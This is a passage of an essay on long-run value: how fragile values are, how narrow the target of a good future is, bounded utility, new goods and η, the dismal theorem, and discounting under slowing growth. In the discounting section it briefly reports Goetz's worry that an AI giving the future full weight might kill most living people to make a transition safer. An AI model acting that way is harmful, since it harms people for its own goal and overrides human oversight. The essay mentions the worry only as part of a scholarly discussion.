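The step about random outcomes is the weakest. The results on heavy-tailed errors show that extreme selection returns the target to its average only in some cases, and keeps improving the outcome in others. It also matters how two sets of values differ. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, observed that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are quite specific. They remove one thing entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. But if one utilitarian's perfect pleasure were 95% as good by another's standard, the second would lose only 5% of what he wanted.

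Whether people with similar values would reach the same values after reflection is a separate question from whether slightly different values lead to very different futures when someone optimises for them intensely. Other people's ideal futures are worthless to us only if our values still differ after reflection and small differences are enough to ruin the outcome by our standards. Carlsmith calls the hope that human values converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

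A commenter on the essay suggests another way out. Part of what I want is for you to get what you want, so my optimum would include something for you. How much depends on how quickly additional resources lose value. Suppose Alice controls all 20 billion galaxies within reach and gives her own projects a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1. If value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, she maximises 0.9a + 0.1b, where a and b are their shares, and gives Bob nothing. If value rises with the square root of each share, she gives him 1/82 of the total, about 240 million galaxies. That would be plenty if Bob's wants are modest, but not if he also wants as many galaxies as possible.

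In the same discussion, one participant objected that Carlsmith's reasoning would also imply that ordinary population growth makes each of us worse off, since it adds people whose values differ from ours. But a world of 8 billion people is probably better for its members than one of 800 million, because more people means more trade and more inventions. Another participant answered that the essay is about someone who can rearrange the whole universe, whereas people in ordinary life share many concerns and mostly care about one another. This answer seems right, but it makes the danger depend on concentrated power as well as on differing values.

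Carlsmith draws a similar lesson. We live together partly because checks and balances keep our neighbours from getting absolute power, so we never find out what they would do with it. But a balance of power protects a person's values only if someone with power shares them or cares about her. She gains little if two agents split the universe equally but one wants only staples and the other wants only drawing pins.

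Carlsmith's later work, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), is more cautious about fragility itself. He says he has yet to see anyone work out the theoretical case for it rigorously, and he gives exceptions, such as people who mainly want to prevent suffering and could be content with any future without it. He also suspects that the debate relies too heavily on the idea that every agent has determinate values-on-reflection which it tries to follow, an idea close to the one Steiner rejects. He still accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for long-term goals that are not exactly right would leave a nearly worthless world.

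Carlsmith distinguishes recognising something from maximising it. Someone with a slightly odd concept of a cat can sort photographs of cats quite well, even unusual ones, but the oddity would have a much larger effect if they tried to make the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith uses this to argue that rules for rejecting bad actions can tolerate more error than goals for the whole future. By the same reasoning, a utility function might be good enough to identify catastrophes but not to choose the best possible world.

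### How narrow is the target?

Carlsmith compares one person's ideal future with another's, while Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many likely futures come close to the best one. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one as good as the top one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. A future has a value of 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia".

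A moral view is easygoing if a wide range of futures count as mostly great even when people don't try especially hard to bring about the best outcomes. It is fussy if very few futures do, say less than 1%. To test whether an easygoing view is plausible, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably call this a wonderful future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it would be, in absolute terms.

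A future society that seems good might still fall far short of what was possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a society that stays around one star wastes almost all the value it could have created. People might own conscious digital minds as property, or give them votes and so hand over control to beings with different values. They might ban the most valuable experiences, or lock in values they had barely thought about. The inhabitants might not notice any of these errors. There is also no obviously safe choice. Some environmentalists would like people to leave other galaxies untouched, which total utilitarians would see as a waste of nearly all possible value.

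One way to model the value of a future is as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A low score on one factor then makes the total low, however high the others are.

| Scores on five factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If the five scores are independent and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03. The top quarter of futures are each worth at least 0.034, and the top thousandth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that, or 0.24.

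These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The five scores may not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to choose a good population size. If all five were always equal, the average value would rise to 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as a future in the top thousandth. If value were the average of five independent scores instead of their product, about 69% of futures would reach that level. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying the scores with the example of someone whose life goes well except for severe depression or chronic pain. This example makes it plausible that some goods depend on one another, but not that all the important ones do.

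Their more general argument concerns how value depends on total resources. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A mostly great future then requires controlling most of the reachable universe, since a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. It also requires using those resources well. Suppose a civilisation controls 80% of all resources, uses a tenth of them in the best possible way, and the rest in ways one-hundredth as good. It achieves 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or less than 9% of the possible value.

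Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones. Wealth, city sizes and the effects of health programmes all have a few enormous values and many small ones. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. All this is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. Someone could also object that people have no settled preferences between exotic kinds of experience and would not acquire any by learning more. If so, many uses of a galaxy might be equally close to the best by their standards.

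Linear views also imply that extreme gambles are worth taking. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. If the reachable universe has 10²² equally useful stars, the gamble's expected value is about 10¹⁷ times as high. This is one reason to prefer bounded utility, but a bounded view isn't necessarily easygoing.

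The ceiling might apply to the universe as a whole. Suppose the universe's value is 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000,000), where n is the number of civilisations as good as ours could be, and there are a billion others. This value never exceeds 1, but one more civilisation changes the total so little that the curve is practically straight over that range. If we achieve half our potential, we add almost exactly half the value we could have added, as on a linear view.

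The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on whether we apply the ceiling to total goods and total bads separately or to the goods minus the bads. Suppose x star systems of good are worth x/(1 + x), and the same amount of bad is worth minus that. One star system of good is then worth half the ceiling.

| Future | Value if goods and bads are separate | Value if bads are subtracted first |
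|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² stars, all good except one | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² stars, all good except 1,000 | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| Half of 10²² stars good and half bad, plus one more good star | almost 0 | 0.5 |

If goods and bads are totalled separately, a tiny proportion of bad prevents a mostly great future. If bads have no floor or weigh more than goods, an even smaller proportion is enough. Subtracting bads from goods first gives an easygoing view. Its drawback, shown in the last row, is that adding a single good star to a universe that is half terrible raises its value from 0 to 0.5.

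Moorhouse and MacAskill raise another problem for views about the difference we make rather than how good the universe is. Any such view can rank one option above another even when the other gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of goodness. They conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible set of views is easygoing.

People who are unsure which view is right need a common scale for all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, to a bold one, with a 70% chance of eutopia but a 10% chance of dystopia. They consider someone who gives equal credence to a linear view, a view with a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. If she assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, the bold option comes out far worse than extinction, because the worst future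 has a value of −10,000 on the view without a floor. If she instead matches the views on outcomes whose value they seem to agree about, the bold option comes out well ahead. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the functions alone don't determine which scale to use.

The analysis also sets aside views on which some futures can't be compared, including the view that present values have many equally good extensions. In the example with three economists, a Striving life is worth 2% as much as the best one if only pleasure counts, 100% if only achievement counts, and 33% if both are needed. If all three extensions are equally good, there is no single answer to how close Striving is to the best future.

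### Could people hit a narrow target anyway?

People may be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Future people might similarly set out to create the best possible world. For this to work by agreement alone, most people with power would have to reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it.

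Forethought thinks reasonable extensions of the same values are unlikely to agree about the far future, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may strike most people as alien. They may avoid learning it if moral beliefs automatically motivate people, or learn it and ignore it if they don't. If morality instead depends on each person's idealised preferences, people can reach different answers without anyone making a mistake. Even two people who become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently to want the same future. Different choices about how to reflect, including how far to trust first intuitions, could also lead people to different values.

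Past moral progress offers some hope, but people judge that progress by the values it produced. Much of it also came from groups that campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never would. People might become more generous as growing wealth satisfies their own wants, but Forethought estimates that billionaires so far give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

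Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If hedonists and lovers of wisdom each control half the galaxies and use them separately, each group achieves half of what it could. But suppose each group considers beings who are both blissful and wise 90% as good as its own ideal. Filling every galaxy with these beings would then give each group 90% of what it could achieve.

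Trade works poorly when two groups have linear values and very specific ideas about the best use of resources, like Carlsmith's two utilitarians. Each wants all the galaxies, and a compromise between their ideals may be nearly worthless to both. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care give up their resources. On views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the future's value.

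In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that these arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and that further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is relative to whichever moral view is correct. Anyone who thinks several views are equally good, or that none is correct, would have to choose a standard before giving a percentage.

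## What is wealth worth at levels no one has experienced?

Whether value keeps rising with resources or approaches a ceiling matters for a single life as well as for the whole universe. Someone in the far future might consume a million times as much as people do today, and far more than anyone whose choices economists have used to fit a utility function.

### A small difference in curvature

Economists call the standard curve for flow utility isoelastic, because η is the same at every level of consumption. It can be written so that utility is zero at some base level, such as today's average:

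u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of the base level. As before, η = 1 gives the logarithm of c.

The insurance, tax and questionnaire data that Greaves collected mostly imply an η between 1.3 and 4. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007) fitted a utility curve to American spending on computers from 1977 to 2004, when quality-adjusted prices fell by about 25% a year. The best-fitting curve had an η of 0.993 and matched the quantities people bought almost perfectly.

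This evidence covers a narrow range of consumption. A question about moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 compares amounts that differ by a factor of 2.5. Even living on $1 a day and spending $1 million a year differ by a factor of less than 3,000. If consumption per person grew by 2% a year, it would rise by that factor in about 400 years and reach 10^20 times today's level in about 2,300 years.

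| Consumption, as a multiple of the base level | Utility if η = 0.9 | Utility if η = 1 | Utility if η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 9.95 | 6.91 | 4.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.8 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| 10^20 | 990 | 46 | 9.9 |

It is hard to tell from present data whether η is 0.9 or 1.1, since published estimates differ by far more than 0.2. But at 10^20 times the base level, η = 0.9 gives a hundred times as much utility as η = 1.1. Utility rises without limit if η is 0.9 but can never exceed 10 if η is 1.1.

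Suppose a planner can either guarantee everyone a million times today's consumption or gamble on 10^20 times, with everyone staying at today's level if she loses. If η = 0.9, she should gamble whenever the chance of winning is above 3%, but if η = 1.1, only when it is above 76%.

More precise data about present choices wouldn't show whether utility has a ceiling, because that depends entirely on η at levels of consumption nobody has observed. Suppose η is 0.9 up to a million times the base level and 1.1 beyond it. People at today's levels of consumption would make the same choices as if η were 0.9 throughout, but their utility could never exceed about 70.

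In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones weighs the growth that AI might bring against the risk that it causes human extinction, and the result can depend heavily on η. With η = 1, large gains in consumption can justify a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2 or more, only much smaller risks are worth taking. At η = 2, utility cannot exceed 1, and someone with ten times the base level of consumption has a utility of 0.9. If she started from the base level, halving her consumption would lower her utility by 1, which is as much as unlimited wealth could raise it.

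### A society with nothing but horses

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell argues that choosing the right η wouldn't solve the problem, because a single quantity called consumption can't describe societies with very different goods. He imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If the same u(c) applied to both societies, the American would have to consume more than an infinite amount.

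*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. He couldn't have bought antibiotics at any price.

The pleasure a man with a million horses might take in feeling like Genghis Khan comes from having more than other people. To remove it, Trammell multiplies everyone's horses equally and compares a middle-class member of the Horde with a middle-class American. He still thinks, from intuition rather than measurement, that the American is better off.

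Economists often treat new goods as a problem in measuring inflation. In this approach, which Nordhaus has described, a new good is worth the extra income a person would need to be as well off without it as she is with it. Trammell objects that for some new goods no income would be enough, because no quantity of older goods, such as horses, would make up for lacking them.

Some amount of extra income does seem able to make up for not having computers. Greenwood and Kopecky calculate that an American in 2004 would have needed about 4% more income to be as well off without them, with a plausible range of 2% to 14%. To get a finite figure, they had to modify the isoelastic formula. With η above 1, the standard version assigns a utility of minus infinity to a person with no computers, which makes the gain from inventing them infinite.

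Trammell's own model can accommodate a modest gain from each new product. He replaces u(c) with a sum over goods. Let N be the range of goods available and C a person's total consumption. If all goods cost the same, she divides her spending equally and consumes C/N of each, so

U(C, N) = N · u(C/N)

where u is isoelastic with η above 1. Trammell adds a condition so that people with very low consumption can go without some goods. Each good can provide at most 1/(η−1), so the ceiling on total utility is N/(η−1), and it rises as the range of goods grows. If η = 2, someone with only horses can never reach a utility of 1, while someone with 10 units of each of ten goods has a utility of 9.

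Now suppose η = 2 and someone divides 1,000 units of consumption among 100 goods, which gives her a utility of 90. If one good disappeared, 9% more consumption would make up for it. If five disappeared, she would need 1.8 times as much consumption, and if nine disappeared, 8.3 times. If ten disappeared, no amount would be enough, because utility from the remaining 90 goods can never reach 90. Studies that value one product at a time can therefore find only small gains, even if no income could compensate people for losing a large group of products.

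This result requires goods to be complements, meaning that more of one can't fully replace another. Growth models since Paul Romer's 1990 paper have usually treated new goods as substitutes. In such a model with four goods, effective consumption might be the square of the sum of the square roots of their quantities. Someone with 25 units of each has an effective consumption of 400. She can reach the same level with only two of the goods if she has 100 units of each, so doubling her total consumption makes up for losing two of the four goods.

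Some new products are clearly substitutes for existing ones. A loaf twice the usual size offers nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. Trammell acknowledges this and suggests interpreting N as the number of goods different enough not to replace one another. His ceiling rises only when inventors add to that number.

### Interest rates when new goods keep arriving

In the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, the value of an extra unit depends on a person's total consumption. In Trammell's model, it is (C/N)^(−η), which depends on consumption per good. If consumption grows at rate g_C and variety at rate g_N, consumption per good grows at g_C − g_N, and the value of an extra unit falls at η times that rate. A saver needs enough interest to offset this fall and her pure time preference, so

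r = δ + η(g_C − g_N)

If consumption and variety both double, an extra unit is worth as much as it was before.

Nordhaus's 2008 values gave a discount rate of 5% a year. With the same values and variety growing by 1% a year, Trammell's version gives 1% + 2 × (2% − 1%) = 3%. At that rate, preventing a million dollars of climate damage a century from now is worth about $50,000 today instead of $6,700. People should also save more, since their descendants will have better things to spend the money on.

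An economist who overlooked new goods would underestimate η. In this example, she would subtract δ from the 3% interest rate, divide the remaining 2% by consumption growth of 2%, and get an η of 1, when the true value is 2.

Economists do find such a discrepancy. When people choose between safe and risky investments, they behave as if η were high. They hold bonds even though shares have returned much more on average, and the size of this gap is known as the equity premium puzzle. But when people decide how much to save, they behave as if η were low, since they put money aside for a future in which they expect to be richer. The standard formula uses the same η for both decisions. In Trammell's model, people can face sharply diminishing returns at any one time and still have a strong motive to save, because the range of goods will be wider later. He doesn't claim that new products are the main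 explanation for the discrepancy.

The model also reconciles the view that giving to the poor today does a great deal of good with the view that preventing damage to much richer descendants is worth a high price. These views are hard to hold together in the standard formula. Suppose η = 2 and one person consumes four times as much as another today. An extra unit of consumption is worth 16 times as much to the poorer person. In the standard formula, an extra unit would be worth only a sixteenth as much to descendants who consume four times as much as people do now. But in the model, if the range of goods has also quadrupled by then, the extra unit would be worth as much to them as to people now, apart from pure time preference.

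New products may also weaken people's motive to prevent existential catastrophe. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on prevention because they gain little from further consumption. New products give people better uses for their money. Trammell suggests that longtermists might therefore want to slow the arrival of new products for a time, even though these products drive most of the long-run growth in welfare in his model.

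### Does the ceiling really rise?

Trammell guesses that new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption but not reversed it. In his equation, this means variety has grown, but more slowly than consumption. He expects the value of an extra unit of consumption to fall if growth speeds up. In the 2026 essay *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, he says he has "no idea" how people will value variety against quantity at far higher incomes.

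The invention of new goods may also stop when people still need them. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) models people who can have all they want of any one good but never tire of variety. Suppose c units of a good give utility c − 0.05c², which peaks at 5 when c is 10. If someone who has 10 units of each of ten goods gives up two units of each, she loses only 2 units of utility in total. Half of the 20 units she frees could be used to invent an eleventh good and the other half to supply her with 10 units of it, for a gain of 5. A planner would therefore never leave people satiated forever.

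Saint-Paul shows that a market might create too few new goods. Prices depend on production costs, so they don't show that people gain nothing from another unit of an existing good. Inventors then have too little incentive to create new ones. People who expect few new goods also save less, which raises interest rates and makes invention less profitable. The same economy can therefore end up with a wide or narrow range of goods, depending on what people expect.

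Household budgets show some evidence of satiation. Saint-Paul cites estimates by Moneta and Chai (2014) in which spending on many kinds of goods stops rising above some level of income. Spending on leisure services peaked in the 1968 data, but the peak later disappeared, perhaps because firms offered new kinds of leisure. Changes in relative prices can also remove a peak, as they probably did for energy after the oil shock, so the leisure data are only weak evidence that new products overcome satiation.

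Status and habit pose a more serious problem for Trammell's optimism, because they can explain the same saving behaviour without any gain in welfare. In "keeping up with the Joneses" models, such as Jordi Galí's 1994 model, people care partly about how much they consume relative to others. Someone whose income tripled overnight might have little use for another dollar, but if everyone's income triples over 30 years, she still wants the dollar because her neighbours have become richer too. In models of habit formation, she wants it because she has become used to consuming more.

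We can't distinguish these explanations using interest rates alone. If we subtract N/(η−1) from Trammell's utility function, people's saving decisions stay the same, because nobody can choose N for herself, but the ceiling becomes zero however many goods there are. Like the points added to every coffee lover's score, this change makes a large difference to which future is best.

Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* infers how fast flow utility grows from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. A year of life is worth its flow utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. The utility of an extra dollar falls at the interest rate minus δ, so economists can calculate the growth of flow utility without assuming a fixed u(c). For example, if the value of a year of life grows by 5% a year, the interest rate is 4% and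 δ is 1%, then the utility of an extra dollar falls by 3% a year and flow utility grows by about 2%.

Trammell and Jones use this method to estimate that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. A fixed logarithmic or isoelastic function implies that it has only about doubled. But their result depends heavily on the interest rate, and if the correct rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. Economists can't yet say with confidence how much better off people have become within living memory, so they are poorly placed to value a millionfold increase in consumption.

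### The same failure near zero

An isoelastic utility function can't be bounded both above and below. With η = 0.9, utility never falls below −10 but rises without limit as consumption grows, while with η = 1.1, it never rises above 10 but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Most estimates of η are above 1, so economists usually choose a function that is unbounded below, and they also have no data on consumption near zero.

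Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how this can affect a long-run calculation. In his model, consumption is 1 today and an uncertain amount c in about two centuries. He asks how much people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit then. Leaving aside pure time preference, the answer is the average of c^(−η) over possible futures.

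If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this average is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Once Weitzman allows for that uncertainty, the distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose a fall of 20 in the logarithm of consumption is 1,000 times less likely than a fall of 10. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth about 485 million times as much after the larger fall. The value of the extra unit therefore grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. More observations make extreme falls less likely, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them.

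To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he bases on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of civilisation's collapse. With η = 2, if people value survival at 100 times their consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. An extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today, so a one-in-a-million chance of ending up there adds about 0.01 to the answer. If they value survival at 1,000 times their consumption, the minimum is about 0.1% of today's level, an extra unit is worth about a million times as much, and the same chance adds about 1. The answer therefore depends on how much people value survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

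*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) argues in reply that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. Nordhaus's main criticism is that utility shouldn't fall to minus infinity at zero consumption. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. With isoelastic utility and η above 1, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

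Nordhaus also doubts that real disasters have a heavy enough tail. Using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he looked at falls over ten-year periods and took 3 as a typical exponent for how quickly larger falls become rarer. He concluded that the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This threshold seems too high by one, because if the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its present level is proportional to c³, the average of c^(−η) is already infinite when η = 3.

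For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimated exponent was only 2.36, which is within the range for η inferred from insurance purchases. But that estimate is imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses are also doubtful evidence about a global one, in which no country would be left to send aid.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus used isoelastic utility in all his climate models, so his objection to it shows that his own conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of function. Weitzman makes the same complaint about economists' formulas for climate damage. Suppose two formulas both divide consumption by one plus a damage term, and both predict a 2% loss of consumption at 2.5°C of warming. The loss at 10°C is 24% if the damage term rises with the square of temperature and 99% if it rises with the sixth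 power.

Nordhaus is right that isoelastic utility gives absurd advice about zero consumption, but anyone who replaces that utility function has to decide how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose η = 2 at ordinary levels of consumption. To remove a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome, people should give up about 0.01% of their consumption if its utility is −100, but half if its utility is −1,000,000. Household insurance choices are equally consistent with both utilities.

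## What changes if resources grow more slowly than exponentially?

Long-run calculations usually assume that consumption grows by a steady percentage each year. Physics probably rules this out beyond the next several thousand years. If growth is subexponential, meaning that any steady percentage rate eventually overtakes it, even a tiny discount rate can make the distant future count for almost nothing. A policy of speeding up growth can then go from excellent to almost worthless.

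### Why growth has to slow

Hanson (2009) calculates in *Limits To Growth* that if the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years, it would be 10^200 times its present size after 10,000 years. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

The often-quoted 10^200-fold increase in output over 10,000 years requires growth of about 4.7% a year. At 2%, output would multiply by about 10^86, which is still 10^16 of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. The economy would reach one per atom after about 8,100 years. Nobody could have collected all those atoms by then, since a ship travelling at the speed of light would have crossed less than a tenth of the Milky Way.

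Vinding (2020) draws similar conclusions about energy and computation in *The future of growth*. Energy would run short much sooner than atoms. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy about 1,100 years later.

A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume after t years is proportional to t³. If matter were evenly spread, the civilisation's resources would grow at the same rate as the volume, which is 3t²/t³, or 3/t, per year. That is 2% a year after 150 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. Real matter is clumped, and the Milky Way is a thin disc, so resources would often grow more slowly. Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe would slow growth further.

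### Could value grow without more matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson in Econlib's *robins atoms* (2009) with a thought experiment. Suppose the universe contains one person and one really good virtual reality machine, in which he is a god. More atoms would do little for him. Value may lie in how matter is arranged, and people get better at arranging it. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* points out that a modern physics textbook takes no more material to make than an ancient one but contains far more useful information.

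Having a huge number of possible arrangements to try doesn't show that the best ones are enormously better than those we already have. *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, estimates that the Earth has about 10^50 atoms. Just by choosing which of them to remove, people could make 2^(10^50) different patterns, far more than they could explore in 100 billion years. But almost all of these patterns could be worthless, just as almost every book in a library of all possible books would be gibberish.

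In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky (2021) answers readers who thought creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. Utility theory gives one way to test their idea. Suppose the value of a single life rose by 2% a year for 10,000 years. If death scores 0 and a good life today scores 1, the later life scores 10^86. Someone with a good life today should then accept almost certain death for a slightly better than 1 in 10^86 chance of the later life. That chance is far smaller than the chance of guessing which atom in the galaxy a stranger has in mind. Hardly anyone would accept, which suggests that the value of a life can't grow like this. The evidence is weak, though, because it relies on present people's preferences about a life nobody has lived.

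Economic output might keep growing exponentially for longer than value does, because each extra unit of output may add less utility than the last. If utility is logarithmic, steady percentage growth in consumption adds only a constant amount of utility each year. The essay on cause priority replies that utility could instead be proportional to a small power of output, such as its tenth root. Output growth of 2% a year would then raise utility by about 0.2% a year, which is still exponential. Under either function, raising utility still requires more output.

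### Discounting the galaxy

Phil Goetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, combined slow growth with a discount rate. He imagined a civilisation spreading from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light, with utility in each year proportional to the number of stars it has reached. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc, so the number of stars grows roughly with the square of time, at about 120t² after t years. He then halved the weight of utility every ten years, because investments had doubled in value about that often. The value of year t, seen from the start, is therefore proportional to

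t² · e^(−at), where a = (ln 2)/10 ≈ 0.069

The exponential term always wins in the end. The share of the total that arrives within the first T years is

1 − e^(−aT) · (1 + aT + (aT)²/2)

For T = 10 this is 3.3%. Goetz instead reported that only 3.3% arrives after the first ten years. His total of 6,006, which leaves out the constant factor of 120, was correct, but he mistook the 5,805 still to come after year 10 for the amount that had already arrived. A commenter pointed out the mistake, and several computer programs confirmed the commenter's result.

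The correction moves the cut-off, but the far future still counts for almost nothing. The value of a year peaks around year 29, the first century contains about 97% of the total, and everything after the first thousand years contributes about 2 parts in 10^27. A planner with these weights would value a billionth of a second in year 29 more than everything that happens in the galaxy after year 1,000.

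Without discounting, by contrast, most of the value comes late. If the value produced each year grows with the cube of time, the total up to year T is proportional to T⁴. The second half of the period therefore contributes about 94% of the total, whether the period lasts a thousand years or a billion.

Even a very low discount rate eventually outweighs cubic growth. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the discounted value of a year peaks after 3,000 years of expansion, and 99% of the total arrives within about 10,000 years. If value instead grew by 0.2% a year forever, later years would always count for more than earlier ones at the same discount rate. The weight a planner gives to the distant future therefore depends on her growth forecast as much as on her discount rate.

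Some people discount the future because they don't want tiny effects on remote generations to override everything else. Goetz worried that an AI that gave the future full weight might kill most living people to make a dangerous transition safer. But a discount rate is an unreliable safeguard against this. If new physics allowed exponential growth after all, a discount rate below the growth rate would let the distant future dominate again. One commenter on Goetz's post said that his concern for strangers in distant galaxies was limited, and that it made no difference to him whether they lived in five years or a billion. A ceiling on utility would represent that attitude better than a discount rate, because his concern would still be limited if growth were exponential.

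Goetz's version has another odd consequence because he discounts by experienced time. He supposed that future minds might run a hundred times faster than ours, which would make them a hundred times more impatient in calendar years. By the same rule, someone frozen while others settle the galaxy would experience no delay, so her best plan would be to stay frozen until they had finished.

### A market rate is not a preference

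Goetz defended his discount rate as the one "computed by the collective intelligence of all the investors on Earth". The rate is about 7% a year, which doubles a value every ten years. As with Nordhaus's 5%, most of such a return usually does not reflect pure time preference. Goetz applied the full 7% to utility, so he treated investors' expectation of becoming richer as indifference to future people.

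A second mistake remains even if we use the rate only for its proper purpose of comparing amounts of consumption. Suppose consumption per person grows with the cube of time and has done so for 150 years, so growth is now 2% a year. With η = 2, the Ramsey equation gives the discount rates in the table.

| Years since the process began | Growth rate | Discount rate if δ = 0 | Discount rate if δ = 1% |
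|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 1.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |

If an economist in year 150 observed a discount rate of 4% and applied it to the next thousand years, she would expect people to become hundreds of millions of times richer, when they would become only about 450 times richer. She would therefore undervalue an extra unit of their consumption by a factor of roughly a trillion. She would not see the mistake in her data, because growth would slow by only about an eighth of a percentage point over the next decade. If the new resources supported a larger population instead of making people richer, growth per person would be zero and, with δ = 0, so would the correct discount rate.

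Using a market interest rate to discount the far future is an example of extremal Goodhart. The rate is a reasonable proxy for how people trade off consumption over the next few decades, when growth is roughly steady. A planner who applies it over a thousand years treats a rate that reflects temporary growth conditions as if it were a permanent preference.

A comment on Goetz's post explains the error well. Investors who discount future payments at the market rate may have a utility function that values later assets less for their own sake, at exactly that rate. Or they may care about some distant goal, and prefer money now because they can invest it and have more to spend on the goal later. Both descriptions predict the same trades today. But discounting for the second reason is, in the commenter's words, "conditional, not eternal", because it lasts only as long as investments keep growing.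 The commenter finds the second description closer to plausible, and says the first "extrapolates rigidly from the present".

The comment then describes a hypothetical case in which these investors build successors that contain the discount rate but no record of its purpose. A charitable foundation could make the same mistake. Suppose its founder wants to do as much good as possible, no matter when, and returns are 7% a year. She writes into the charter that a benefit today counts for 7% more than the same benefit a year later. Later, returns fall to 0.5%. The trustees can spend a sum now to provide either 100 units of benefit today or 200 units in a century. If they invested the sum instead, it would pay for only about 165 units in a century, so the founder would choose the 200. Under the charter, those 200 units count as only 0.23 units today, so the trustees choose the 100.

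Goetz replied to his critics that any discounting other than exponential discounting is inconsistent, citing Yudkowsky's "Against Discount Rates". But a zero rate is also consistent, and a changing market rate creates no inconsistency if everyone foresees the changes, so consistency is no reason to keep using the 7% rate in the future.

### How long does an improvement last?

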